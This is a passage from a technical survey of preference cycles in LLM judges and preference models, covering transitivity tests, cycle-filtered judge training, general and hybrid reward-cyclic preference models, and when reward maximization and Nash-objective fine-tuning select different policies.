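Their rates can be converted if they dropped every triple without a chain and the labels A, B and C are arbitrary. A transitive triple then forms a chain only when B happens to be the middle answer, which is one time in three, whereas a cyclic triple always does. A violation rate of $v$ among testable triples corresponds to a share of all triples of

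$$\frac{v}{3-2v},$$

or about 1.6%, 4.4% and 5.7% for the three judges. That is close to the range Gupta and Kumar found.

Swapping the order of the answers lowered Gemini's accuracy against human preferences by 2.0 percentage points and Llama's by 1.7, and changed GPT-4o's by only 0.5. The two judges with more cycles were therefore also more sensitive to position, though accuracy is a crude measure of this because flipped verdicts can cancel out. All three judges matched the human choice 68% to 69% of the time even though their cycle rates differed by a factor of three, so in these data the cycle rate is a poor predictor of how often a judge agrees with people.

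### Repeated choices and several orderings

*Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober, 2025) applied psychologists' tests of transitivity to ten versions of Meta's freely available Llama 2 and Llama 3 models. The tests used five sets of five gambles, and three of the sets came from Tversky. For each of six ways of writing the odds and payoffs, each model chose between the gambles in each pair 20 times, ten times in each order.

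Song and colleagues then tested weak stochastic transitivity and the mixture model, in which each choice follows a transitive ranking drawn at random, against a model with no constraints. They found substantial evidence against transitivity in only 11 of 600 tests, ten of the mixture model and one of weak stochastic transitivity. All 11 involved versions that Meta had fine-tuned for chat or following instructions, and seven involved the smaller Llama 3 Instruct model. Six occurred in the format that showed odds as percentages and payoffs with a dollar sign, though formatting should not affect a preference.

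A model can pass these tests without having any preferences. A model that always chose the gamble presented first would choose each gamble in a pair half the time, because the tests pool both orders, and win rates of one half satisfy both definitions of transitivity. The base versions, which lack the fine-tuning, could have passed this way.

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) reports larger tests on seven models with downloadable weights, including Qwen 3.6 35B and Gemma 4 31B, both from 2026. The models chose between pairs of items within four sets of 50. Two sets called for judgement (which joke is funnier, and which of two people a runaway car should sacrifice), and two had right answers (which city has more people, and which isotope has the longer half-life). Every pair appeared in both orders and with four wordings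 of the instructions.

Their test measures violations of strong stochastic transitivity. They rank the items by Borda score, take every triple in which A ranks above B and B above C, and average the shortfall

$$\max\big(\max(p_{AB},\, p_{BC}) - p_{AC},\; 0\big).$$

For win rates of 0.7, 0.7 and 0.6 the shortfall is 0.1. To see how large the average would be by chance, they fit a single increasing curve that converts the gap between two Borda scores into a win rate, and simulate 1,000 datasets from it. The curve stands in for every model that gives each item one score and adds independent noise, including the Bradley-Terry model. (The substitution is an approximation that works best when the scores are not too spread out, so the claim to have ruled out all such models is slightly too strong.)

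The observed shortfall was larger than chance in nearly every combination of model and item set. Chawla and colleagues checked that it persisted within each single wording and order, where the typical excess ranged from almost zero for Qwen 3.6 35B on cities to 0.09 for OLMo 3 7B on the moral dilemmas. Fixing the order controls poorly for position bias, which can produce a cycle when the order is fixed. The test on the pooled data is more convincing on position bias, because each order appears equally often and a constant bonus for the first item would average out. Many of these violations may not be cycles, but some are. GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

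Chawla and colleagues propose that the models' choices come from several consistent rankings. In their version of the mixture model, ranking $k$ applies with probability $\pi_k$ and has its own scores $\theta_{ik}$, and a fair coin replaces it with probability $\alpha_k$:

$$p_{ij} = \sum_k \pi_k\left[\frac{\alpha_k}{2} + (1-\alpha_k)\,\sigma(\theta_{ik}-\theta_{jk})\right].$$

They fitted it to four fifths of the pairs and used it to predict the rest. In most cases it predicted them at least as well as a single ranking did, with the largest gains on the moral dilemmas and the half-lives.

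Several rankings could reflect competing criteria, and the paper interprets the rankings on jokes and moral dilemmas as different value systems. The best support for this is that human choices on the same dilemmas also split into several rankings. But the two main rankings of Gemma 3 12B don't follow any clear principle, and one of them favors sparing pregnant women but sacrificing children in pushchairs. The rankings on factual questions are even harder to explain by values. DeepSeek-R1 14B places Denver third among the 50 cities in two of its rankings and 41st in the dominant one, which reflects confusion about Denver rather than a difference of opinion.

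Several rankings cannot be the whole explanation either. For Gemma 3 12B, the fitted model, which allowed up to five rankings, has only one each for the jokes, the cities and the half-lives, yet Gemma's choices violate strong transitivity more than chance allows on all three.

### Cleaning cycles out of a judge's training data

Yu and colleagues treat a judge's cycles as defects to remove. They train a small judge, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on filtered verdicts from the much larger Qwen2.5-Max. For each prompt, the larger judge compares every pair of answers from 14 models in both orders. If its verdict depends on the order, the pair counts as a tie.

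They then look for groups of three or more answers in which a chain of preferences and ties leads from every answer to every other. (Without ties, these are the tiers with more than one response that Liu and colleagues describe.) Within each group they discard the preferences and rank the answers again by number of wins. They train only on the original verdicts that agree with the new ranking, about 80% of them.

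Among answers from seven other models, the share that belonged to such a group was 68% for Qwen2.5-Max and 82% for the small judge before training. Training on the unfiltered verdicts lowered the small judge's share to an average of 64%, and training on the filtered ones lowered it to 50%. Removing a random 20% of the verdicts instead made practically no difference, so the gain came from which verdicts the filter removed, not from the smaller dataset.

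A single upset can make these shares very large, so they can look alarming next to the other cycle rates. If a judge ranks seven answers perfectly except that the worst beats the best, all seven belong to one group, although only five of the 35 triples are cyclic. If the verdicts were coin flips without ties, about 96% of answers would be in such groups. Ties also raise the share. In the example with the bonus of 1.5, all three answers would count toward it, even though the judge's underlying scores rank them perfectly.

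The filter probably also helps by reducing position bias. When the larger judge's verdict flips with presentation order, at least one of its two verdicts must disagree with the new ranking, and the filter removes it. The small judge therefore gets fewer examples in which position decided the outcome.

Agreement with human annotators rose from 66.5% to 67.1% on average after filtering. That is a gain of about four questions out of the roughly 650 in the human data, which is too small to conclude that filtering helped, though it does not appear to have done harm. If the removed verdicts had carried much information about what people prefer, agreement should have fallen. But the human data have only two answers per question, so they cannot show whether filtering also removed cycles that people share.

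### Comparing the rates

The studies' headline figures range from under 1% to 68%, mainly because they count different things.

| Study | What the rate counts | Coin-flip judge | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, with ties | Prompts with inconsistent verdicts on three answers | 52% if wins, ties and losses are equally likely | 4.0% to 8.4% (GPT-4-Turbo), 20.9% to 22.9% (GPT-3.5-Turbo) |
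| Xu and colleagues, no ties | Prompts with a strict cycle among three answers | 25% | 0.2% to 2.9% |
| Gupta and Kumar | Triples of summaries that form a cycle | 25% | 0.8% to 4.1% |
| Jahan and colleagues | Chains of two preferences that the third verdict contradicts | 50% | 4.7% to 15.3% |
| Yu and colleagues | Answers in a group joined by cycles or ties | about 96% without ties | 68% (Qwen2.5-Max) |

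The rates in the first four rows, converted to strict cycles per triple, are mostly between 0.2% and 6%. These rates are far below chance, but they aren't corrected for the cycles that a little noise would produce even in a judge with perfectly transitive preferences. Song and colleagues account for such noise, as do Chawla and colleagues, but the models they tested chose between gambles, jokes, people, cities and isotopes, not responses to a prompt.

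Most of the cycles among responses look like noise or bias. They concentrate where answers are close in quality or where the verdict changes with the order of the answers. They appear even when the judge has a single criterion, and reversing or removing them does not reduce judges' agreement with people. The moral dilemmas are the best case for competing criteria, though only some of the rankings there make sense as principles. Among responses, the nearest thing to evidence of competing criteria is a handful of cycles on prompts where GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts did not depend on the order. The judge produced one such cycle with plain instructions and ten when it reasoned, used a checklist and could declare ties.

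Researchers would have to show a judge each pair of the same three answers in both orders and under several wordings to tell whether a cycle comes from competing criteria or from noise. Only a cycle that comes from competing criteria should keep its direction. Jahan and colleagues asked the identical question three times and took the majority, which is a weak version of this test because they used a temperature of zero, at which a model gives nearly the same answer each time.

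Cycle rates could well be higher in training than in these studies. A self-play method compares several samples from the same model, which will often be closer in quality than answers from different models, and GPT-4-Turbo's cycles were most common among answers of similar quality. None of these studies reports how often the best answer is part of the cycle, which also matters.

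## Preference models that can represent cycles

Training for the Nash objective requires an estimate of how often raters prefer one response to another. If the preferences contain cycles, the model that supplies this estimate has to be able to represent them. Several designs can do this, and their developers report that they predict preferences better than a Bradley-Terry reward. It is much less clear that cycles are the reason, because researchers have so far tested these models either on cycles they built themselves or on benchmarks that contain no cycles.

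### Models that read both responses together

The most direct design puts the prompt and both responses into one input and trains a language model to predict which response the rater chose. One version adds a small classifier on top of the last token. Munos and colleagues, who worked on summaries, prompted the model to output 1 or 2 and trained the score it gives to one particular token. The prediction for A against C isn't constrained by the predictions for A against B and B against C, so the model can represent any table of win rates.

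For the same reason, its predictions for a single pair can be inconsistent. A language model processes text from left to right, so swapping the two responses can change the prediction, and the estimated probabilities that A beats B and that B beats A may not add up to one. According to *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, shuffling the order during training helps, but the output stays highly asymmetric. LLM judges have the same position bias, and it can create cycles that aren't in any rater's preferences.

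Pairwise reading also takes a lot of compute. Comparing every pair among $K$ responses takes $K(K-1)/2$ passes through the network, which is 10 for five responses and 2,016 for 64, or twice that if each pair is run in both orders. A scalar reward takes one pass per response.

Developers who only want the best response can skip most of the pairwise comparisons. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) shuffles the responses, compares the first two, and then compares each winner with the next response, which takes $K-1$ comparisons. If one response beats all the others, this procedure finds it. Among three responses in a cycle, however, the last one always wins, because it beats the winner of the first comparison. Self-play training can't use this shortcut because it needs every response's average win rate.

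### The general preference model

*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* introduced the general preference model, which still needs only one pass per response. The network takes the prompt and one response as input and outputs a vector instead of a single number. A fixed formula then computes the preference between any two responses from their vectors.

In the smallest version the vector has two coordinates, $v_i = (a_i, b_i)$ for response $i$. To score $i$ against $j$, turn $v_i$ by a quarter turn, which gives $(-b_i, a_i)$, and take the inner product with $v_j$:

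$$s(i,j) = a_i b_j - b_i a_j, \qquad P(i \succ j) = \sigma\big(s(i,j)\big).$$

The matrix that performs the quarter turn is skew-symmetric, so swapping $i$ and $j$ only changes the sign of the score. The two win rates for a pair therefore add up to one, and a response ties with itself. This removes the position bias by design.

If both vectors have length one, the score is the sine of the angle from $v_i$ counterclockwise to $v_j$. A response beats those less than half a turn ahead of it and loses to those less than half a turn behind. To build a cycle, place three responses 120 degrees apart:

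$$A = (1,\,0), \qquad B = (-0.5,\;0.866), \qquad C = (-0.5,\,-0.866).$$

The score of A against B is $1 \times 0.866 - 0 \times (-0.5) = 0.866$. The score of B against C is $0.433 + 0.433 = 0.866$, and the score of C against A is also 0.866. Each response beats the next with probability $\sigma(0.866) = 0.70$.

The Bradley-Terry model is the special case in which every response has the same second coordinate. With $v_i = (r_i, 1)$, the score is $r_i - r_j$. All the vectors then point into the same half of the plane, so they can't go around the circle and no cycle is possible. More generally, writing $a_i = u_i v_i$ and $b_i = v_i$ for two numbers $u_i$ and $v_i$ gives

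$$s(i,j) = v_i v_j (u_i - u_j),$$

which is the model with a strength and a consistency that Bertrand and colleagues fitted to chess and StarCraft. Their result that such a game is either entirely transitive or entirely cyclic applies here too. Two coordinates are enough for a cycle, but not for a cycle with a clearly better response above it.

Larger versions use $k$ blocks of two coordinates each and add up the blocks' scores with weights that depend on the prompt:

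$$s(i,j \mid x) = \sum_{l=1}^{k} \lambda_l(x)\,\big(a_{il}\, b_{jl} - b_{il}\, a_{jl}\big), \qquad \lambda_l(x) \ge 0.$$

The scale gate, a separate part of the network, computes the weights from the prompt alone. In the example, a weight of 0.8 instead of 1 would lower the three win rates from 0.70 to two-thirds, the strongest cycle that pooling consistent annotators can produce.

With enough blocks, the model can reproduce any table of preference scores. The proof uses $n$ blocks for $n$ responses and stores the table in the vectors. We can infer little from this about a trained network, which has to predict the vectors of responses it has never seen and in practice has between one and four blocks.

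Training works as it does for a scalar reward, with the pair's score in place of the reward difference:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{(x,\,y^+,\,y^-)} \log \sigma\!\left(\frac{s(y^+, y^- \mid x)}{\beta}\right).$$

The designers divide the score by $\beta$ because they fix each vector's length at 1. With a weight of 1, the score cannot exceed 1, so without the division no predicted win rate could exceed 73%. They chose $\beta = 0.1$ using validation data, which raises the limit to 99.995%. With this setting, three vectors 120 degrees apart form a cycle in which each is predicted to beat the next almost every time, unless the scale gate shrinks the score.

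The designers suggest that each block may come to capture a different aspect of quality, such as helpfulness or style. Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *General Preference Reinforcement Learning*, read the three blocks of their model roughly as helpfulness against verbosity, factual accuracy against fluency, and safety against directness. This interpretation makes the model attractive for other reasons, but it sits awkwardly with the case from cycles. If each block only measured how much of some quality $q_l$ a response has, the score would be

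$$\sum_l \lambda_l(x)\big(q_l(y) - q_l(y')\big) = \sum_l \lambda_l(x)\,q_l(y) - \sum_l \lambda_l(x)\,q_l(y'),$$

a difference of two totals. That is a scalar reward, and weights that vary with the prompt don't change this, since raters only compare responses to the same prompt. To get a cycle, the weight on each quality must depend on which two responses the rater is comparing.

### Learning cycles built from ratings

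To test whether the model can learn cycles, its designers used the triples they had found in UltraFeedback. These triples form a cycle only if the rating criterion (instruction following, honesty, truthfulness or helpfulness) changes from pair to pair. The network has to predict the winner from the prompt and responses alone, without the criterion as input.

Both models started from Gemma 2B, a small open model from Google. The table gives the percentage of pairs on which each model predicted the labelled winner.

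| Criteria in the cycle | Bradley-Terry reward | General preference model |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty, truthfulness, helpfulness | 62.4% | 100% |
| Instruction following, truthfulness, helpfulness | 61.6% | 100% |
| Instruction following, honesty, helpfulness | 50.0% | 100% |
| Instruction following, honesty, truthfulness | 62.9% | 100% |

The paper concludes that a Bradley-Terry reward behaves like a random guess on such data. This slightly understates its accuracy, because a ranking can get two of the three pairs in a cycle right. Any scalar reward can therefore reach at most 66.7% accuracy, and three of the four results are close to that limit.

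The perfect scores show that the network can fit cycles in practice as well as in theory, but not that it would recognise a cycle among new responses. The datasets are small, the network went through them 50 times, and the designers tested it on different pairs of the same responses it had trained on.

Nor does it show that any rater has these preferences. Nobody judged the three pairs as the labels say. The designers do argue in an appendix that cycles also occur in UltraFeedback when the criterion stays the same, and give two examples. One is a request for the history of the Mississippi Arts Center, with these ratings out of five:

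| Response | Instruction following | Honesty | Truthfulness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: mixes the centre up with other institutions | 2 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| B: right institution, with major errors | 3 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| C: thorough, but about a different museum | 5 | 4 | 3 | 5 |

The argument is that A beats B because it is more accurate, that "some evaluators" prefer B to C because B discusses the right institution, and that others prefer C to A because C is more thorough. The appendix reports no votes, and the ratings conflict with the first two claims. B is rated higher than A for truthfulness, while C is rated higher than B on three of the four criteria and has the highest average of the three. In the second example, about a school cooking competition, A is said to beat B even though B is rated higher on three criteria. These examples show how people could disagree in ways that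 might produce a cycle if they divided in the right proportions, but neither example is an observed cycle.

### Gains on a benchmark of pairs

The designers also compared the two kinds of model on RewardBench, a benchmark that checks whether a reward model prefers the better of two responses to questions about chat, safety and reasoning. They trained both on about 80,000 comparisons from the public Skywork collection. With Gemma 2B as the base model, the Bradley-Terry reward scored 74.85% and the best general preference model 82.29%, a gain of 7.4 points. With Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, the gain was 1.3 points, from 90.56% to 91.90%.

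These gains cannot come from cycles in the benchmark, because it has none. Each item is a pair of responses with a known winner. A scalar reward of one for every winner and zero for every loser would score 100%, so the Bradley-Terry model's mistakes aren't due to the limits of scalar rewards.

Cycles in the training data could in principle have made the scalar reward worse on the benchmark, but there are simpler explanations. The general preference model has a larger output, a prompt-dependent scale and vectors of fixed length, any of which may help a network to learn. It can also fit preferences that are transitive but not additive. In the earlier example, A beats B 70% of the time, B beats C 70% and A beats C only 60%. Three vectors, each about 76 degrees from the next, with a weight of 0.87 reproduce these rates exactly, and A is still the best response.

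The size of the gain depends heavily on the baseline. In *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) retrained both models on the Skywork comparisons and retested them on RewardBench.

| Starting model | Experiment | Bradley-Terry reward | Best general preference model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* | 74.85% | 82.29% | 7.44 |
| Gemma 2B | Huang and colleagues | 79.76% | 80.99% | 1.23 |
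| Llama 3.1 8B | *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* | 90.56% | 91.90% | 1.34 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Huang and colleagues | 90.46% | 91.14% | 0.68 |

On the 2B model, the two experiments differ mostly in the score of the Bradley-Terry reward, which was almost five points higher in Huang and colleagues' experiment. Their models with two or four coordinates scored within 0.7 points of the original results for those sizes. The best original model had six coordinates, a size they did not try. The Bradley-Terry reward may have scored higher because Huang and colleagues divided the scores by 0.1 in the loss for every model, whereas the original paper's stated Bradley-Terry loss, at least for the cyclic datasets, has no such division.

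On the 8B model, the general preference model's design details matter about as much as the choice between a scalar and a vector. The original paper reports results for 16 versions, which vary in vector size and in whether they use the scale gate and the fixed length. Their averages ranged from 90.18% to 91.90%, a wider spread than the reported gain, and three did worse than the Bradley-Terry reward.

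### Separating the score from the cycle

Huang and colleagues propose a hybrid reward-cyclic model. They object that the general preference model represents everything by rotation, which may not work well when some responses are simply better than others. They compare preferences to the board game Stratego, where a marshal outranks nearly every other piece, but a mine destroys the marshal and a miner can defuse the mine. They say it is a hypothesis that human preferences over model responses look like this.

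The hybrid model gives each response both a scalar reward and a vector, and adds the two kinds of score:

$$s(i,j \mid x) = \underbrace{r_i - r_j}_{\text{transitive}} + \underbrace{\sum_l \lambda_l(x)\,\big(a_{il}\, b_{jl} - b_{il}\, a_{jl}\big)}_{\text{cyclic}}.$$

Like the Hodge decomposition, this splits log-odds into scores and a cyclic component. Suppose A, B and C have the same reward and the vectors from the earlier example, and a fourth response, D, has the same vector as A but a reward two points higher. Then D beats A 88% of the time, B 95% and C 76%, while A, B and C still form their cycle.

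Their main theorem concerns dominant responses like D, which beat every member of a cycle. If such a response also beats everything else, the unpenalized Nash policy always gives it, so a preference model that fitted the cycle but failed to represent D's dominance would do harm. The first part of the theorem is that a general preference model with one block can never represent both a cycle and a dominant response, while a model with two or more blocks sometimes can. In a single block, D beats only responses less than half a turn ahead of it, but the members of a cycle must spread around the whole circle.

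The second part claims that for any fixed number of blocks, there is some cycle that the model cannot represent together with a dominant response. The proof doesn't establish this. It puts the cycle's responses at the same angles in every block and shows that no vector can then beat them all. But the same cycle also fits into a single block, which leaves the others free for D, and Huang and colleagues use that arrangement to prove the first part. The claim holds for a cycle that needs every block the model has and in which each response's scores against the others add up to zero. The vectors then also add up to zero, so any added response's scores against them do too and cannot all be positive. A general preference model with a block the cycle doesn't need can represent a dominant response, and the hybrid model's advantage is more likely to be that it learns one more easily.

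The synthetic tests support this reading. Huang and colleagues again took responses from UltraFeedback, built a cycle of three by switching criteria, and added a fourth response that beat the others on all the chosen criteria. Of the six pairs per prompt, three involve the dominant response and three belong to the cycle. Accuracy first rose from 50% to about 75%, the level expected if a model has learned the dominant response and guesses on the cycle. It then rose towards 100%. The hybrid model passed the first stage faster than a general preference model with two blocks and ended with higher accuracy. The general preference model with one block failed to learn the cycle, as the theorem predicts. These results all come from data with a cycle in every prompt.

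The test on other data used RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench in which the model usually has to pick the correct answer out of four. The scores are averages over six domains, including factuality, maths and safety.

| Model | Starting from Gemma 2B | Starting from Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry reward | 55.93% | 70.10% |
| General preference model, 2 coordinates | 55.32% | 70.08% |
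| General preference model, 4 coordinates | 56.40% | 69.69% |
| Hybrid model, 2 coordinates and a reward | 57.63% | 70.95% |
| Hybrid model, 4 coordinates and a reward | 57.12% | 70.67% |

The hybrid model beat the best alternative by 1.23 points on the smaller model and 0.85 on the larger one. The general preference model can in principle represent cycles just as well, but it beat the Bradley-Terry reward in only one of four comparisons. If the hybrid model's gains came from representing cycles, the general preference model should have made similar gains.

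Huang and colleagues emphasise the Ties domain, where several answers are correct and the model should not favour one of them arbitrarily. They say the hybrid model's lead there validates its handling of non-strict preferences. But the scores in that domain move in steps of 0.98 points, which implies 102 questions, and the lead over the best alternative is one question for both starting models. Judging by the steps in the other domains, the whole benchmark has fewer than 2,000 questions, which gives each overall average a standard error of about 1.3 points. Part of this error cancels because all the models answer the same questions, but a one-point lead from a single training run is still weak evidence. As with the original RewardBench, a scalar reward could also answer every question correctly.

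### An ablation that would test for real cycles

Huang and colleagues ran ablations, removing the scale gate, the limit on the size of the reward, and the fixed vector length one at a time to see what each contributed. On the smaller model, this usually lowered the average, by up to 1.1 points. On the larger one, some removals raised the average and others lowered it, and the highest average of all (71.25%) came from a version without the fixed vector length. None of these ablations removed only the cyclic part.

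The Bradley-Terry reward is roughly the hybrid model without its vectors, but comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of representing cycles, because the vectors do more than that. The cyclic term is purely cyclic only if the vectors average to zero, and Huang and colleagues found an average of about (0.13, −0.51) in one of their models. The term can therefore give a response an average score of up to 53% of the largest possible score. Much of what the vectors learned could be an ordinary ranking, as Huang and colleagues partly acknowledge.

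A cleaner ablation would keep the trained network fixed and split its output. For each prompt, it would compute the full table of pairwise scores among several responses and apply the Hodge decomposition to it. The part that comes from scalar scores gives a second set of predictions, which differs from the first only in lacking the cyclic component. If the full table predicts new human votes better, the cyclic component has captured something real about human preferences.

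Even that would not quite show cycles, because preferences that are transitive but not additive also have a cyclic component. Chawla and colleagues' test of language models' choices partly addresses this problem, because its single-ranking baseline allows any increasing curve, not just the logistic one. Their mixture of rankings would be a useful third model to compare, since the only cycles it can represent are those that consistent raters produce when pooled. Fitting human votes on their moral dilemmas took the equivalent of about 2.6 equally common rankings. But their method relies on comparing the same 50 items many times, whereas a preference model for text has to predict votes on responses it has not seen.

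Triples for which the full table predicts a cycle would provide the decisive evidence. Scalar scores cannot agree with all three links of a cycle, so on at least one link they predict the opposite winner or a tie. Researchers could collect human votes on those links and count how often people agree with the full table. They would also need votes on the remaining links to check that people agree with the table there too.

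This would take far fewer votes than looking for cycles without a model. Opposite cycles normally cancel out when researchers pool single votes from unrelated triples. Because the model predicts each cycle's direction in advance, researchers can combine votes from thousands of different triples into one count. If the model always predicts the right direction and people prefer the predicted winner two-thirds of the time, about 70 votes on the disputed links give an 80% chance of detecting that preference. If the majority is only 52.7%, as in the earlier example with three groups of noisy annotators, it takes about 2,700 votes.

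## When the two objectives choose different policies

A reward model's failure to represent a preference cycle matters for fine-tuning only if it changes the policy that training reaches. Reward maximization and the Nash objective sometimes lead to different policies, but several of the reasons are unrelated to cycles. Examples with two or three responses are enough to distinguish the reasons, because both policies can be calculated exactly.

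### When the Bradley-Terry model holds and the policy is free

With the same three responses, whose rewards are 0, log 2 and log 9, reward maximization without a penalty always gives the best response, because any other response lowers the average reward. The Nash policy does the same, because it must win at least half of its comparisons with any other policy. A policy that gave the best response half the time and the middle one otherwise would win only 34% of its comparisons with a policy that always gives the best.

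Liu and colleagues prove the general version. If the Bradley-Terry model is true, no two responses are tied and the penalty shrinks to zero, then both objectives lead to the response with the highest reward, which is also the Condorcet winner.

The two objectives also agree in cases where proponents of the game might expect a difference. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, consider two responses that are almost tied. The Bradley-Terry model always fits two responses, since a single reward difference can match a single win rate. If 50.1% of raters prefer the first response, both objectives lead to a policy that always gives the first, and if the share drops to 49.9%, both lead to one that always gives the second. Swamy and colleagues use two equally large camps to argue against reward maximization, but a small error in an estimated preference probability would also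 make the unpenalized Nash policy always give one camp's preferred response. The Nash objective allows mixtures of the two responses only at an exact tie, where any mixture is allowed.

### A high average reward and a low win rate

Now suppose that the Bradley-Terry model is still exactly true, but the developer has to choose between two imperfect policies. The first gives a response with reward 20 a tenth of the time and a response with reward 0 otherwise. The second always gives a response with reward 1. The first has the higher average reward, 2 against 1, but its win rate against the second is

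$$0.1 \times \sigma(20-1) + 0.9 \times \sigma(0-1) \approx 0.1 \times 1.00 + 0.9 \times 0.27 = 0.34.$$

Reward maximization picks the gamble, and the Nash objective picks the steady policy, which wins 66% of the time.

The objectives disagree because rewards have no upper limit but win rates do. Once a response is several points ahead, it wins nearly every comparison, so a larger lead raises the average reward but not the win rate. If the top reward were 9 instead of 20, the gamble's average reward would fall to 0.9 and reward maximization would choose the steady policy, but the gamble's win rate would still be 34%.

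This choice arises when something ties a policy's good and bad outcomes together. Otherwise, the policy could give the response with reward 20 every time. A neural network, for example, uses the same parameters for every prompt, so a change that makes its answers 19 points better on one prompt in ten may make them one point worse on the other nine. The arithmetic is then the same as for the gamble.

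Munos and colleagues construct a closer example with the rewards 0, log 2 and log 9. They allow only policies that give the worst response exactly twice as often as the best. The policy with the highest average reward, 0.73, gives the worst response two-thirds of the time and the best one-third. A policy that always gives the middle response has an average reward of 0.69, but it beats the other policy in 50 comparisons out of 99 and beats or ties every policy in the set. The margin is tiny, so this example shows only that the objectives can differ. The gamble shows that the difference can be large if the reward gaps are large.

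Constraints can even produce a cycle among policies, as in the dice example from Munos and colleagues, where three policies produce numbers from 1 to 9 and the higher number wins. If those numbers have rewards of 10 to 90, the Bradley-Terry model reproduces the contest almost perfectly. All three policies have an average reward of 50, so reward maximization does not distinguish between them. But each policy beats the next in the cycle about five times in nine, so if a developer could choose only among these policies and their mixtures, the Nash solution would use each a third of the time.

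### How the penalty changes the two solutions

The most common restriction on a policy is the penalty for moving away from the reference model. Reward maximization with the penalty multiplies the reference probability of each response by $\exp(r/\tau)$. The penalized Nash policy has a similar form. If we hold the opponent's policy fixed at $\pi^*$, a player's problem is ordinary reward maximization, with the win rate against $\pi^*$ as the reward. At the equilibrium the solution to that problem must be $\pi^*$ itself, so

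$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{P(y \succ \pi^* \mid x)}{\tau}\right),$$

where $P(y \succ \pi^* \mid x)$ is the probability that $y$ beats a response drawn from $\pi^*$. Game theorists call this a quantal response equilibrium, as *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) points out. Because the policy appears on both sides, the formula has to be solved numerically in most cases.

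The exponential factor is never zero, so the penalized Nash policy can produce exactly the responses that the reference model can. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024) also derives this property. The same holds for penalized reward maximization. Both trained policies are therefore mixed whatever the preferences are, so varied answers after training for the Nash objective do not necessarily mean that the preferences contain a cycle.

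If the Bradley-Terry model holds, a response with a higher reward also has a higher win rate against any opponent. Both objectives then rank responses in the same order, but they differ in how much more probability they give the better ones. With two responses, the win rates against any mixture of the two differ by $p - \tfrac12$, where $p$ is the probability that the better one wins. In the earlier example, where the rewards are log 2 apart and $p = 2/3$, reward maximization with $\tau = 0.1$ produced the better response 1,024 times as often as the other. The Nash objective with the same weight produces the better response only about five times as often.

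Much of this gap comes from a difference in scale. For small reward differences, $p - \tfrac12$ is about a quarter of the difference, so the Nash objective with a weight of $\tau$ behaves roughly like reward maximization with a weight of $4\tau$. If the reference model gives each of the three earlier responses, with rewards 0, log 2 and log 9, a third of the time, reward maximization with a weight of 1 gives them 8%, 17% and 75% of the time. The Nash objective with a weight of 0.2 gives them 9%, 16% and 75% of the time.

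Comparing the two methods at the same weight can therefore make a weaker penalty look like a better objective. Some developers limit divergence from the reference model instead of penalizing it, but *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) proves that, for both objectives, the policy found under such a limit also solves the penalized problem with some weight. Comparing trained models that have moved equally far from the reference model would be fairer.

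Rescaling cannot remove the difference when the reward gaps are very large. Suppose the reference model produces a brilliant answer once in a million tries, with a reward 20 points higher than that of its usual answer. With a weight of 1, reward maximization raises the odds of the brilliant answer to 485 to 1. The Nash objective raises them from 1 in a million to only 1.65 in a million, because the brilliant answer can at most win every comparison. Under the Nash objective, making the two answers equally likely would take a weight of about 0.036. The limit on what an answer can gain by winning protects the policy if the 20 points are an error in the reward network, but slows learning if they are real.

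### A Condorcet winner with a lower reward

If the Bradley-Terry model is wrong, the two objectives can choose different policies even when the policy is unconstrained. Suppose three annotators rank three responses A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. Liu and colleagues give this example with different labels. A beats both B and C by three votes to two, so A is the Condorcet winner. All five annotators prefer B to C.

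| Response | Against A | Against B | Against C | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B has the highest Borda score because it narrowly loses to A but beats C unanimously. The Nash policy always gives A. Reward maximization without a penalty always gives B, because a Bradley-Terry model fitted to balanced comparisons ranks responses by Borda score.

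To see why, write $p_{ij}$ for the share of votes that response $i$ wins against response $j$, and suppose there are very many comparisons, spread equally over the pairs. The fitted rewards minimize

$$-\sum_{i \neq j} p_{ij} \log \sigma(r_i - r_j).$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $r_i$ to zero gives

$$\sum_{j \neq i} \sigma(r_i - r_j) = \sum_{j \neq i} p_{ij}.$$

The left side is the total of the model's predicted win rates for response $i$, and the right side is the total of its observed win rates. The fit therefore matches each response's total, though it may get every pair wrong. Adding one half to both sides, for a comparison of the response with itself, makes the left side $\sum_j \sigma(r_i - r_j)$ over all responses $j$, which is the same increasing function of $r_i$ for every response. So a response has a higher reward than another exactly when it has a higher total, and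 hence a higher Borda score.

In the example, the fitted rewards are 1.55 for B, 1.24 for A and 0 for C. The model predicts that A beats B 42% of the time and beats C 78% of the time. These add up to 120%, as do the two observed rates of 60%, but the model wrongly predicts that A loses to B more often than it wins.

Halpern and colleagues trace the result to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) applied it to language models, showing that a reward fitted to the choices of annotators with different tastes combines those tastes by Borda count. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) restates the proof, and Kim and colleagues conclude that unpenalized reward maximization is the voting rule that elects the candidate with the highest Borda score. The result assumes unlimited comparisons and a network that can represent any reward. Halpern and colleagues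 point out that real reward networks see only a few comparisons per prompt and have to generalize across prompts, which makes the rule harder to see.

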